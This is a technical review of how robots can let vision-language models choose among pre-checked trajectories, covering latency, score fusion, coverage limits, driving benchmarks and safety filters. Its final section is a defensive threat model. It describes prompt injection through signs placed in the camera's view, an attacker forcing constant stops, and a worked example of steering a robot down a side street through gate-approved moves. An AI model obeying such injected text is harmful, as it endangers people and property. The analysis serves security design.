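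This approach fails when something else moves. In 16 seconds, a boat travelling at 5 knots covers about 41 metres. The image also keeps ageing after the answer arrives, because the system never queries the model again. The vessel takes 58 seconds to follow a 30-metre line at 1 knot, so by the end it is relying on an image that is 74 seconds old. A swimmer drifting at 0.3 m/s would have moved 22 metres in that time.

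Slowing down further would reduce the distance the vessel covers while waiting, but it would spend longer on the line. Christensen and colleagues recommend querying a model that responds in under 10 seconds repeatedly, and using a slower model when there is time. Repeated queries would make it possible to revise the choice, but each response would still refer to an earlier list, so the software needs a way to apply it to the current one.

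### Treating an old choice as a preference

Peng and colleagues use the VLM's old answer by finding the current candidate most similar to the trajectory it chose. The software never executes the old trajectory and uses it only to adjust the planner's scores for the current candidates.

To compare them, the software first moves the old trajectory into the robot's current frame of reference, using the distance and rotation measured at the wheels. It then cuts off the part that the robot has already passed. If the trajectory has length L and the robot has advanced s₀ along it, the fraction that remains is

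f = (L − s₀)/L

and the software compares only that share of the 20 points. Halfway along, it compares 10 points. The rest of a new candidate extends beyond anything the VLM chose, so the old answer contains no information about it.

Let D be the mean distance between the matching points. The similarity is

Sim = −D/d

where d is a scale, set to 0.3 metres in the field trial. Identical trajectories have a similarity of 0, and every 0.3 metres of distance subtracts 1.

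The adjusted score should equal the planner's own score S if there is no advice, favour candidates close to the VLM's choice if there is, and return gradually to S as the advice ages. Adding the similarity with a weight that decays over time does all of this:

S_fused = S + λ·exp(−Δt/τ)·Sim

Here Δt is the age of the advice, τ sets how fast it fades, and λ sets how much weight it gets. The robot follows the candidate with the highest S_fused. Peng and colleagues call this score fusion.

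A "stop" answer doesn't fit the formula because it has no points to compare. The prompt partly avoids this problem by instructing the VLM to pick a trajectory so short that it amounts to stopping, if there is one, instead of answering "stop".

### An example with three candidates

Suppose the VLM chose a trajectory along the pavement 2.5 seconds ago. The planner now lists three new candidates and ranks the one across a lawn first. The field trial's settings of τ = 5 seconds and λ = 1 give a weight of exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61.

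| Candidate | Planner's score | Distance from the VLM's choice | Sim | S_fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, across the lawn | 0.50 | 0.90 m | −3.0 | 0.50 − 1.82 = −1.32 |
| B, along the pavement | 0.30 | 0.15 m | −0.5 | 0.30 − 0.30 = 0.00 |
| C, close to the kerb | 0.20 | 0.60 m | −2.0 | 0.20 − 1.21 = −1.01 |

The robot takes B, as the VLM intended, even though the VLM has never processed this list.

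If someone then steps onto the pavement and the planner changes its scores to 0.80 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.18 for C, the fused scores become −1.02, −0.28 and −1.03, so B still scores highest. When the planner's scores lie between 0 and 1, as in this example, they can differ by at most 1, but the similarity term has no lower limit, so old advice can outweigh a very low planner score.

Peng and colleagues also describe probability fusion, which limits the VLM's influence:

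p_fused = (1 − α)·p_planner + α·p_VLM, with α = λ/(λ + 1)·exp(−Δt/τ)

The software turns both the planner's scores and the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1, and then mixes them. For the similarities, it raises e to the power of each and divides by the sum. In the example this gives 0.06 for A, 0.77 for B and 0.17 for C. With λ = 3, the field setting for this method, α is 0.45. Taking the planner's scores in the table as its probabilities, the results are:

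| Candidate | Clear pavement | Someone steps onto it |
|---|---|---|
| A, across the lawn | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| B, along the pavement | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| C, close to the kerb | 0.19 | 0.18 |

In this case, the planner's low score for B is enough to make the robot swerve onto the lawn, but it isn't always enough. If the planner had split its score between the two alternatives, with 0.60 for A and 0.38 for C, B would have won by 0.359 to 0.356.

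Neither formula can therefore replace a gate, but either works well with one. Fusion always chooses from the current list, so if a gate has just removed the unsafe candidates, the induction argument applies whatever the VLM advised earlier. The software wouldn't need a separate check when the VLM's answer arrives. The sidewalk robot, however, has no such gate.

### When advice expires

To keep the advice current, the software sends the VLM a new picture every second without waiting for earlier answers, and uses the answer to the most recent picture that has been answered. With a delay of 2.7 seconds, the advice is between 2.7 and 3.7 seconds old. If the software waited for each answer before sending the next picture, the advice could be up to 5.4 seconds old.

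Peng and colleagues chose gradual decay because a sharp cut-off would switch the advice from fully trusted to ignored, possibly at a bad moment. But they also cut the advice off at 5 seconds, when its weight is still 0.37 (with τ = 5). Between 2.7 and 3.7 seconds, the weight falls only from 0.58 to 0.48, so in the field trial the decay must have worked mainly as a constant discount.

*Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a sharp cut-off 1.8 seconds after the VLM's result becomes available, and the robot then relies on geometry alone. If the model takes a second to answer, the robot may act on a picture that is 2.8 seconds old. Measuring the 1.8 seconds from when the camera takes the picture would be safer.

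### A simulation with a perfect adviser

Peng and colleagues first used a simple simulation to test how delay affects fusion. A robot moving at up to 2 m/s had to follow routes that people had driven, choosing from 12 fixed trajectories. They added noise to the planner's scores and replaced them with random numbers 30% of the time. In place of a VLM, they used a program that always picked the best trajectory but delivered its answer up to 5 seconds late.

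Executing each old choice directly worked poorly once the delay passed 2 seconds, and the success rate was near zero by 4 seconds. With a new query every second, direct execution worked at slightly longer delays, but its success rate fell below 20% at 5 seconds. At that delay, score fusion still succeeded in more than 80% of runs and probability fusion in about 78%.

This shows that an old choice can still contain useful information about which way to go. It doesn't show that fusion can handle unexpected events, because the simulation had no pedestrians or obstacles and the adviser was never wrong. The route also didn't change during the delay, so the advice remained correct. Under these conditions, it makes sense to trust the adviser as much as possible. In a test with a 2-second delay, switching off the decay slightly reduced the error, and so did every increase in λ. Peng and colleagues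 acknowledge this and justify the decay as a safeguard for real-world use.

### Takeovers on the sidewalk

The field trial used five campus routes and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. An operator took over whenever the robot was about to leave the sidewalk, touch something or otherwise become unsafe.

| Method | Takeovers per 100 m | Takeovers per minute | Longest stretch without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 3.49 | 0.99 | 88 m |
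| Execute the old choice, one query at a time | 8.15 | 1.19 | 27 m |
| Execute the old choice, new query every second | 4.40 | 1.15 | 72 m |
| Closest current candidate, one query at a time | 1.74 | 0.46 | 89 m |
| Closest current candidate, new query every second | 2.18 | 0.59 | 87 m |
| Score fusion, new query every second | 1.31 | 0.37 | 95 m |
| Probability fusion, new query every second | 0.87 | 0.24 | 112 m |

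Adding a VLM made the robot perform worse when it executed the VLM's old choices directly, but applying those choices to the current candidate trajectories improved its performance. Probability fusion cut takeovers by 75% compared with the planner alone.

Much of the improvement doesn't require score fusion. Following the current candidate closest to the VLM's choice, without using the planner's scores, cut takeovers by 50% with one query at a time. Adding the planner's scores brought a further improvement. The scores also had more influence in practice than in the three-candidate example. With fusion, the robot typically executed a trajectory much closer to the planner's highest-scoring candidate than when it followed the closest match.

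The figure of 8.15 is high partly because the robot moved slowly. Dividing takeovers per minute by takeovers per metre gives an average speed of about 0.24 m/s for that method, compared with 0.47 m/s for the planner alone. Executing old choices led to more than twice as many takeovers per metre as the planner, but only 20% more per minute. The robot probably spent much of its time waiting, because each trajectory covers 4 seconds and, with one query at a time, the next answer often came more than 5 seconds after the picture used for the current choice. This is still a bad result, since the robot needed help every 12 metres.

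Peng and colleagues report about 35 takeovers per kilometre for the planner alone, 13 for score fusion and 9 for probability fusion, so even the best method would need help about nine times on a one-kilometre delivery. They don't report how far each method drove. If each drove one kilometre, the difference between the two fusion methods could easily be chance, but the larger difference between the planner alone and probability fusion is unlikely to be.

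Old answers are just as dangerous when a model generates motions freely. *AsyncShield* (2026) tested robots that receive their motions from a VLA in the cloud over a poor network. One method joined old and new action chunks smoothly but still steered the robot toward moving obstacles. *AsyncShield* instead corrected old motions for the robot's movement since the picture was taken and gave collision avoidance priority over them.

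### Running the selector on the robot

Running the model on the robot's own computer avoids the network, but that computer is much slower than a data centre. *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026) reports the time per token on a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer common on drones. After optimisation, a model with 2 billion parameters took 0.032 seconds, one with 4 billion 0.062 seconds and one with 7 billion 0.110 seconds.

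At 0.062 seconds per token, an 80-token answer takes 5 seconds, and the 2,150 tokens of hidden reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote would take more than two minutes. Generating a single number takes almost no time, and most of the delay for short answers comes from processing the picture and the prompt. *VLN on the Fly* (2026) used a 2-billion-parameter VLM on the same kind of computer to locate named objects for a drone. The median answer took 0.79 seconds, of which 0.60 passed before the first token. The delay varied little, with 95% of answers arriving within 0.88 seconds. A controller like AESOP could use a much smaller K with such a model than with one in the cloud.

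In *IntentNav*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) built an on-board selector that takes advantage of this for a robot that searches buildings for objects. At each decision, software lists about 18 places to go next, mostly on the edges of the explored area, and a 2-billion-parameter VLM picks one. They added 32 special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for each possible position on the list, so the model always outputs its choice as a single token, with no reasoning or formatting.

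A decision takes about 1.4 seconds on a laptop's graphics processor, and the robot typically has about 1.85 seconds left before it reaches its current waypoint. It can therefore request the next decision before it arrives and keep moving. The margin is small, and decision time grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidate trajectories because each comes with its own picture. In simulation, the robot found its target in 82% of searches, compared with 68% when the same kind of model wrote coordinates as text instead of choosing a candidate.

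Larger models may be too slow for now. *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026) tested VLMs as advisers for drones, where an answer must arrive before momentum carries the drone past the last point from which it can recover. A model with 1.8 billion parameters completed 80% of its missions. One with 11 billion averaged more than 31 seconds per answer, too long for a drone in flight.

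Small models often choose badly, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B did in the sidewalk test. Cai and colleagues overcame this by training their model on 2.4 million decisions from human searches. This was possible because people can demonstrate how to look for a chair thousands of times. Collecting that many examples of burning boats and diver's flags would be much harder.

A robot can also run the fast-alarm approach entirely on board. In *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), a robot searching for objects screens its camera images with CLIP, a light model that measures how well a picture matches a phrase. It passes only promising images to an 8-billion-parameter VLM, which also ranks the places to explore next. A single copy of the VLM handles all these tasks one at a time, so a safety question might have to wait behind a routine one unless the software prioritizes it.

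## What is lost compared with generating motions freely?

A robot that picks from a list of trajectories can fall short of the best possible motion because the list has no good candidate (a coverage error) or because the selector misses a good one (a choice error). A model that generates motions freely isn't limited to a list, but it can still generate a bad motion. A list is therefore worth using if the coverage error it adds is smaller than the errors it prevents.

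On the hard sidewalk scenes, most of the loss came from shortening the planner's list of 64 trajectories and choosing from the shorter list, not from gaps in the original 64.

A gate causes a further loss when it rejects a good motion. If the harbour vessel's gate required 3 metres of clear water on each side of a line, it would reject every line through a 5-metre gap, even though the 2.8-metre-wide ferry would fit with more than a metre to spare on each side.

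Nguyen and colleagues derive a bound that includes all three losses. In terms of their ideal score S, which takes into account the chance of finishing the task safely,

S(best) − S(chosen) ≤ coverage loss + rejection loss + ε

The coverage loss is the gap between the best action in a wider comparison set and the best action on the list. The rejection loss is the further loss from candidates that the filter removes by mistake. The term ε is the largest error the practical score makes when comparing two of the remaining good candidates. A better ranking can shrink only this term. The bound holds only if a good candidate passes the filter and the practical score ranks one above every remaining dead end.

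It also applies only when the software replaces the VLA's action. If no alarm goes off, the robot executes the VLA's own action, which may be a dead end, so the loss can be infinite.

### How many headings are enough?

Suppose all candidates are straight lines. K headings divide a 90-degree fan into equal sectors, with one heading down the middle of each. The ideal heading is then at most 45/K degrees from the nearest candidate, so the largest sideways miss at 10 metres is

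10 · sin(45°/K) ≈ 7.9/K metres

| Headings | Largest angular miss | Largest sideways miss at 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15° | 2.59 m |
| 5 | 9° | 1.56 m |
| 15 | 3° | 0.52 m |
| 30 | 1.5° | 0.26 m |
| 60 | 0.75° | 0.13 m |

Doubling the number of lines in the list halves how far the closest one can be from the ideal path. In open water, an error of half a metre rarely matters, so 15 lines are enough. But if a robot 0.8 metres wide has to pass through a 1.2-metre gap 10 metres ahead, it has only 0.2 metres to spare on each side, and the list needs about 40 lines in different directions to guarantee that one fits. A planner that can locate the gap needs only one line, aimed at the middle, which is a good reason to rebuild the list for every scene.

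Real trajectories also differ in speed, curvature and when the turn begins. Halving the gap between the desired trajectory and the closest candidate in all three properties takes eight times as many candidates, so a fixed list soon becomes very long.

### How far a longer list goes

Planners for self-driving cars can use lists far longer than a VLM could read from a picture, because a small trained network does the scoring. Researchers often compare these planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives that leaves out easy stretches such as long waits. The planner receives sensor data from one moment and returns a trajectory for the next four seconds. In the first version, NAVSIM v1, the result is the PDM score:

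PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C)/12

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. TTC rewards keeping enough time before a possible collision, EP rewards progress, and C rewards comfort. Each runs from 0 to 1, and papers multiply the combined score by 100. A car that gets 0.8 for progress and 1 on everything else scores 92. With no progress at all, it would still score 58 under the formula. A car that leaves the drivable area scores 0, regardless of the other metrics.

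Sun and colleagues first measured how lengthening the list of trajectories affects Hydra-MDP, an earlier planner with a fixed list. They used NAVSIM v2, whose score adds terms such as obeying traffic lights and keeping to the lane. The score rose from 85.0 with 1,024 trajectories to 87.4 with 16,384, and each doubling added 0.45 to 0.78 points. At 32,768, training ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte graphics card.

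Their own planner, SparseDriveV2 (March 2026), avoids this by never scoring most of its 262,144 trajectories. At each decision, the network

1. scores its 1,024 paths and 256 speed profiles separately, and keeps the best 128 paths and 64 profiles,
2. scores these again against the scene, and keeps 20 of each, and
3. combines them into 400 trajectories and scores every combination.

That is 1,872 scores, about 140 times fewer than the number of trajectories. The shortcut can discard a good trajectory early if its path or speed looks poor on its own, so it introduces some selection errors in exchange for much better coverage.

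The network learned from two kinds of target, closeness to what the human driver did and a rule-based program's ratings of each of the 400 trajectories on safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. When driving, the planner predicts these ratings and combines them with the same weights as the benchmark.

Sun and colleagues report these NAVSIM v1 scores for planners with the same image network:

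| Planner | Source of its candidates | PDMS |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | no list, one trajectory | 84.0 |
| Hydra-MDP | fixed list | 86.5 |
| DiffusionDrive | generated for the scene | 88.1 |
| DriveSuprim | fixed list | 89.9 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | generated for the scene | 91.2 |
| iPad | generated for the scene | 91.7 |
| SparseDriveV2 | fixed list | 92.0 |

A dense enough fixed list can evidently match generated trajectories, but a lead of 0.3 points over iPad is too small to show that it is better. The planners that generate trajectories, except TransFuser, also produce several and pick one, so the table mostly compares ways of making a list. TransFuser, the oldest of them, produces a single trajectory.

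SparseDriveV2 has an advantage on NAVSIM because it learned from ratings much like the ones that benchmark awards. It had no such help on Bench2Drive, where it was trained only to imitate. Bench2Drive is a simulator test with 220 short routes, in which the car's earlier choices affect the situations it meets later. SparseDriveV2 completed 154 routes, compared with 152 for HiP-AD and 148 for SimLingo, a driving model that can also follow language instructions. Those differences could easily be chance, but the fixed list clearly didn't stop the planner from doing as well as the other two.

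The loss is easier to see in how smoothly the car drives. NAVSIM v2's extended comfort score compares the plans made at successive moments. Among planners that choose from a fixed list, SparseDriveV2 scores 78.4 and two others score 70.9 and 77.0. DiffusionDriveV2 and TransFuser, which generate their trajectories, score 91.0 and 87.2. The fixed-list planners probably score lower because they have to jump from one entry to another when the ideal trajectory shifts slightly.

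A denser list of trajectories also doesn't give the car a route to follow. Sun and colleagues show cases in which SparseDriveV2 took the wrong route, possibly because it had too little navigation information.

### Mixing fixed and generated candidates

*A Unified Candidate Set with Scene-Adaptive Refinement via Diffusion* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes CdDrive, a planner that keeps a fixed list of 256 typical trajectories and makes a new one from each. It adds random noise to a copy of the trajectory, and a diffusion network trained to remove such noise turns the copy into a trajectory that suits the scene. Another network predicts how the scene would develop under each of the 512 candidates, and a scorer picks one.

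| Candidates | Number | PDMS |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed only | 256 | 87.4 |
| Fixed only | 512 | 87.4 |
| Generated only | 256 | 88.6 |
| Generated only | 512 | 88.4 |
| Fixed and generated | 256 + 256 | 89.2 |

When every set has 512 candidates, the mixture of original and generated trajectories does best. Wu and colleagues explain that keeping the originals helps because the diffusion network tends to change trajectories that were already good, especially in routine driving. The mixture scores only 0.6 points higher than generated candidates alone, and some of that gain could be due to chance in training.

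Doubling the fixed list gave them no improvement, which is surprising given Sun and colleagues' results, since extra coverage should help a short list more than a long one. Perhaps the longer list did contain better trajectories, but the scorer failed to pick them.

*MeanFuser* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case when every proposal is poor. Its planner turns noise into 16 proposals in a single step. To make the proposals differ, the noise is drawn from eight clusters, each based on a typical driving pattern. Another network combines the proposals with the scene and outputs a new trajectory, which may or may not resemble one of them.

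Picking one of the 16 proposals with a classifier scored 88.2 on NAVSIM v1, and rebuilding a trajectory scored 89.0. Averaging the proposals scored 71.2, presumably because averaging a left turn and a right turn often produces a bad path.

Coverage failed completely in 58 test cases, meaning all 16 proposals left the drivable area. Adding the rebuilt trajectory as a seventeenth proposal reduced the number to 48. DiffusionDrive, whose 20 proposals start from a fixed vocabulary, had 84 such cases.

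Of the two hybrids, CdDrive still picks a trajectory from its list, so a gate could check all 512 beforehand. MeanFuser produces a new final trajectory, which would be unchecked even if every proposal had passed. The software would have to run the gate again on the new trajectory and, if that failed, use one of the checked proposals.

### Choosing or writing with the same model

These planners use different networks and training, so comparing them can't show whether a given model does better by choosing a trajectory or writing one. The IntentNav comparison comes closer to testing this, and it found that picking a candidate beat writing coordinates as text. But in SayCan's tests, writing a plan freely and matching each step to a skill did somewhat better than scoring the listed skills by likelihood alone.

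The difference may lie in what the model has to write. Language models are trained on far more phrases like "find a sponge" than positions in metres. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) point out in *Commit2Drive* that text tokens don't encode numerical distance. If the correct digit is 5, standard training treats a 4 as just as wrong as a 9.

Written waypoints can also be dangerous. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Training, Better Flights*, had a VLM write waypoints for a simulated drone. When they examined its failures, they found that the drone consistently flew downwards at the start and then crashed. They added safety instructions to the prompt, had the model write several waypoints and reconsider each, and then used a formula to pick one:

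score = 0.5 · safety + 0.3 · goal + 0.2 · progress

This method has the model choose from a list instead of generating motions freely, but it sets no minimum safety score. With safety weighted at half the total and each part scored from 0 to 1, a waypoint with 0.4 for safety and 1 on everything else gets 0.70. A waypoint with 1 for safety and 0.3 on everything else gets 0.65, so the drone takes the less safe one.

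A list of waypoints has a similar weakness. In indoor navigation, one network commonly proposes waypoints and another chooses among them. *Beyond Waypoints* (2026) notes that the proposed waypoints often overlap with obstacles or ground the robot can't cross, and offers whole trajectories as candidates instead.

Even when a model chooses from a list, its choice may make little difference. Zhang and colleagues examined MindDrive, a driving VLA whose language model picks one of several trajectories. On most frames, the candidates were all the same kind of manoeuvre, so the model's pick hardly mattered. MindDrive's stated decision also contradicted its trajectory on the vast majority of frames.

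In this alternative, the language model picks one of four speed decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) and adds a number, such as the speed to reach. Software first rules out decisions that the scene doesn't allow, and a second network generates the trajectory. The number removes much of the coverage error that a list of four decisions would have. The stated decision and the trajectory disagreed only 1.8% of the time, but this agreement comes from training, and no check enforces it while the car drives. The system completed 123 of the 220 Bench2Drive routes, compared with 154 for SparseDriveV2.

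### Speed

A model that answers in text can choose a trajectory faster than it can write one. Ten waypoints with two coordinates each need at least 20 tokens, which a 4-billion-parameter model on a small drone computer would take about 1.2 seconds to generate. Generating the single number that identifies a chosen trajectory would take almost no time.

VLAs that output action chunks avoid the delay of a VLM that takes seconds to pick a trajectory. In Bolla's tests, π0.5 sent the arm 20 commands a second with only four model calls a second.

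Choosing from a long list of trajectories can also be slower than generating one. Wang and colleagues timed several driving planners on the same graphics card. Hydra-MDP, which chooses from a fixed list, handled 20 scenes a second, while MeanFuser and DiffusionDrive, which generate trajectories, handled 59 and 39. Sun and colleagues don't report the speed of SparseDriveV2.

### Correcting each command

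If free generation is fast and precise, a designer may prefer to keep it and limit it in some other way. One method is to let the model command anything and change the command only when necessary. A control barrier function h(x) measures how far the robot is from breaking a rule, for example its distance to a wall minus a margin. The filter executes the command closest to the model's that satisfies

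dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

so h can shrink only in proportion to how much of it is left.

Suppose a robot is 1.8 metres from a wall and has to stay 0.3 metres away, so h is 1.5 metres. With γ equal to 1 per second, it may approach the wall at up to 1.5 m/s. If the model outputs a speed of 2 m/s, the filter reduces it to 1.5 m/s. When the wall is 0.8 metres away, the limit is 0.5 m/s, and the robot never enters the margin. This simple version assumes the robot can change speed instantly. If the robot brakes slowly, h has to account for the stopping distance.

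*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) lists what a filter of this general kind needs: the robot's state, a model of its motion that is linear in the command, and constraints written as formulas. The diver's flag does not meet the last requirement, whether for a filter or for a gate.

Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, use a language model to supply some of the missing rules. It translates an instruction such as "be quiet around the bed" into an object, a distance and a speed limit. A filter then simulates possible motions and computes V, the largest safety margin that the robot can keep over the next few moments. For each command in a small library, it computes the corresponding margin V′ and keeps the command if

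V′ − V ≥ −γ·V

The filter executes the remaining command closest to the original, so it also uses the original command to choose from a finite, checked list. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't formally guarantee safety at later steps, because it looks only a short way ahead and samples motions at random.

A filter works better than a list when the rules are easy to write and the task needs precision. It leaves the model's command unchanged away from obstacles, so there is no coverage error. It does worse when the robot needs a different plan. If the model steers the robot straight at a pillar, the closest safe command is usually to approach more slowly, and the robot stops in front of it. A list that includes a path on each side of the pillar lets the selector choose a way around.

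Another option is to steer the model while it generates a trajectory. *Risk-Guided Diffusion* (2025) did this for robot navigation and found only modest gains over a basic safety filter. It attributes this partly to a lack of variety in the trajectories that current models produce, which means coverage errors can occur even when the model isn't choosing from a list.

### Masking actions that break a rule

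Some VLAs write each action as a token from a fixed vocabulary. *SafeDec*, by Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, filters these tokens before the robot acts on one. Engineers write the safety rules in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities such as distance and speed. Chatbot developers use similar methods to force a model to write valid JSON, but software can check JSON from the text alone. *Constrained Decoding for Robot Foundation Models* explains that a robot's safety rules are about where it ends up, so the software has to simulate each action with an approximate model of the robot.

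The method, first released in 2025, has a hard and a softer version. If π(a) is the VLA's probability for action a, and ρ(a) measures how comfortably the simulated result satisfies the rules (negative for a violation), the two amount roughly to

hard: π(a) if ρ(a) ≥ 0, otherwise 0

soft: π(a) · exp(λ·ρ(a))

after which the software rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here is an example with made-up numbers and λ = 2:

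| Action | VLA's probability | ρ | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.70 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Turn left | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Turn right | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The soft version still ranks the action that breaks the rule highest. Only the hard version blocks that action, and *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) cautions that its guarantee covers only the constraint that someone has written down.

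With hard masking, the candidates are the actions in the VLA's vocabulary. A simulation rules out those that fail its check, and the VLA's own probabilities determine which of the rest is chosen. The main difference from choosing among trajectories is that each candidate covers only a single action, so the robot is more likely to reach a dead end.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a method adapted from SafeDec that resembles the soft version, using a list of the VLA's 12 most likely actions. In their simulated homes, this comparison method cut safety costs sharply but also completed fewer tasks. They then added small errors to the robot's movements in the fetch task. The adapted method made the robot safer on average, but it completed 23.1% of tasks without any violation, compared with 28.6% for the VLA alone.

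Masking unsafe actions works better than offering a list of drawn trajectories when the vision-language-action model (VLA) already chooses from a small vocabulary of whole actions, because masking needs no picture and no second model. It doesn't fit VLAs such as π0.5, which refine noise into a chunk of actions and have no tokens to mask. It is also awkward when a model outputs a separate token for each direction of movement, since software can't check whether a step to the left is safe until the model has also chosen how far up the arm will go.

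### New paths to goals that a VLM has named

Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, let foundation models choose where to go and what to avoid, and leave the path to a planner. Their system, FORTRESS, does the slow part before anything goes wrong:

1. Every so often during normal operation, a VLM marks places in the camera image that match a description such as "empty, horizontal building roofs". This takes about 5.8 seconds on a drone.
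2. A reasoning model lists ways in which the surroundings could be dangerous, such as "high temperature" or "near human". This takes 4 to 16 seconds, depending on the model.
3. Software turns these phrases, and descriptions of scenes known to be safe, into vectors. For each danger, it sets a distance within which a new description counts as hazardous.
4. After an alarm, a planner searches for a path to one of the marked places. If it finds no safe path, it tries another place.

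For a path τ, the planner looks at the worst point for the worst hazard and tries to make it as harmless as possible:

minimise over τ: max over hazards h and points x on τ of θₕ(x)

where θₕ(x) is positive if x is too close to hazard h. Physical obstacles count as one of the hazards. The software accepts the path only if the result is zero or less.

On the drone, planning took 1.28 seconds on average, much less time than querying a large model after the alarm. In simulation, FORTRESS produced safe plans more often than a version of AESOP, which doesn't avoid hazards of this kind on its way to safety.

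Recognising the hazards is the weak point. Ganai and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of dangerous and safe descriptions classified correctly. With the best vector model for each data set, FORTRESS reached 97% for boats, 90% for cars and 90% for a real four-legged robot on a building site. The best reasoning models reached 83%, 86% and 87% when asked directly. But the best vector model was different for each data set. The one that scored 97% on boats scored 73% on the real robot, where it caught only 59% of the dangers. A designer who has to pick one model in advance should expect lower accuracy than FORTRESS's best results.

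The thresholds also limit only false alarms. The software sets them so that at most a chosen share of known safe descriptions triggers one. It has no examples of danger to learn from, so nothing limits how many hazards it misses.

FORTRESS is better than a list when all the prepared escape routes are blocked but another way out exists, because its planner can draw a new path. In a sense, the VLM still works from a short list, since the drone can only go to places the VLM has marked. Unlike AESOP, FORTRESS doesn't keep a recovery path available at every step, so it may find none after an alarm. A drone over a crowded street may be better off with a few poor options that are certain to exist than with the chance of a better one.

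### Tasks that involve contact

Lists do worst when a robot has to touch things. Suppose an arm must bring a plug to within 1 mm of the right position along each axis, somewhere in a 10 cm cube. Candidates can be 2 mm apart, which makes 50 along each axis and 125,000 in total. Getting the angle right to within 1 degree as well, over a range of 20 degrees about each of three axes, multiplies the number by 1,000, to 125 million. A planner could place its candidates near the socket, but only if it knows the socket's position to within a millimetre.

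Even the right trajectory may fail after the first touch. The plug may catch on the rim, and the arm must then shift or tilt it in response to the forces it measures. A path fixed in advance can't include that response, and choosing a new path four times a second is probably too slow. A gate would also have trouble predicting the friction and contact forces.

Methods that limit freely generated motions have some of the same difficulty. A barrier function can fairly easily cap the arm's speed or keep it out of a region, but limiting how hard the plug presses requires a model of the contact. Free generation isn't reliable here either. In Qin and colleagues' tests on simulated arm tasks, both GPT-6 Astra and the best purpose-trained policy succeeded less than a quarter of the time.

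For such tasks, a list of skills, like SayCan's, is more promising. Each candidate is a policy that reacts to the forces on the arm. The foundation model chooses "insert the plug", and the policy generates the motion freely. This mostly removes the coverage problem within the skill, but the software can no longer check the motion in advance. It can check whether the arm may start the skill, and it has to limit the arm's speed and force while the skill runs.

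## What can an attacker still achieve?

The induction argument holds even if an attacker controls the selector, so a good enough gate still prevents collisions. But the attacker can disrupt the robot's task or exploit hazards the gate has no rule for, and the argument fails if the attacker can feed the gate false information.

Security researchers recommend a similar restriction for software agents, mainly because of prompt injection, in which text that a model should treat as data changes its behaviour. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe an "action-selector" pattern, in which a language model only translates a request into one of several predefined actions. They call such an agent immune to prompt injection, provided that no results of those actions return to the model. A customer-service chatbot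 that only sends links can meet this condition, but a robot can't, because each motion changes the camera image that the model receives next. Anyone who can put a sign in the camera's view can therefore pass text to the model.

### If the attacker controls every answer

An attacker with full control of the selector can pick the worst candidate every time. For the harbour vessel, that might be a path across a dive site. The attacker can also pick unsafe candidates that the gate has passed by mistake. With 15 candidates and the gate error rate of 0.1% assumed earlier, a robot that chooses twice a second would execute up to 108 unsafe candidates an hour, compared with about seven if it chose independently of the gate's errors.

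An attacker can also make the model answer "stop" every time. This is probably the easiest outcome to cause, because in the harbour design a timeout, an invalid reply and an empty list all lead to station-keeping too. Stopping is a bigger problem for a ferry in a busy channel, where it would obstruct other vessels, than for a delivery robot on a sidewalk, which would only fail to deliver.

The attacker can also steer the robot somewhere else through a series of permitted moves. Suppose a delivery robot should drive straight along a street. Each move is 2 metres long and can curve by up to 15 degrees. The attacker picks the sharpest left curve six times and then goes straight:

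| Moves so far | Total turn | Distance from the route |
|---|---|---|
| 2 curves | 30° | 1.0 m |
| 4 curves | 60° | 3.8 m |
| 5 curves | 75° | 5.7 m |
| 6 curves | 90° | 7.6 m |
| 6 curves and 40 straight moves | 90° | 87.6 m |

The robot ends up far down a side street, where someone could be waiting to steal it. None of the 46 moves hits anything, and the robot can stop safely after each one, so the gate passes them all. To prevent this, the gate needs a rule about the route. If the robot has to stay within 5 metres of the route, the gate rejects the fifth curve.

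The harbour vessel is less exposed to this because it makes only one choice per alert. The repeated queries that Christensen and colleagues recommend would give an attacker more choices to influence.

### Six points of entry

Most attackers would control only one part of the system. The table compares the worst outcomes for a model that generates motions freely, with no separate safety filter, and for one that chooses from a list of pre-checked trajectories.

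| Point of entry | Free generation | Checked list |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Any motion the robot can make, including driving at a person | The worst listed candidate, a wrong destination or constant stopping |
| Text or objects in the scene | The same, caused by anyone who can put something in view | The same as for the instruction, plus a collision if the object also deceives the gate |
| Overlay and labels | Usually none to attack | The robot follows a different listed candidate from the one the model meant |
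| Perception behind the gate | No gate to deceive, but false perception can mislead the model into a collision | A collision, or a gate that rejects everything |
| Candidate generator | None to attack | Only useless options, or any motion at all if candidates skip the gate |
| Network link | Forged commands, so any motion | Any listed candidate, or the fallback if the attacker blocks the link |

The list of pre-checked trajectories helps most against malicious instructions and forged replies, because software on the robot still limits what they can make it do. The list helps least when an attacker deceives the gate.

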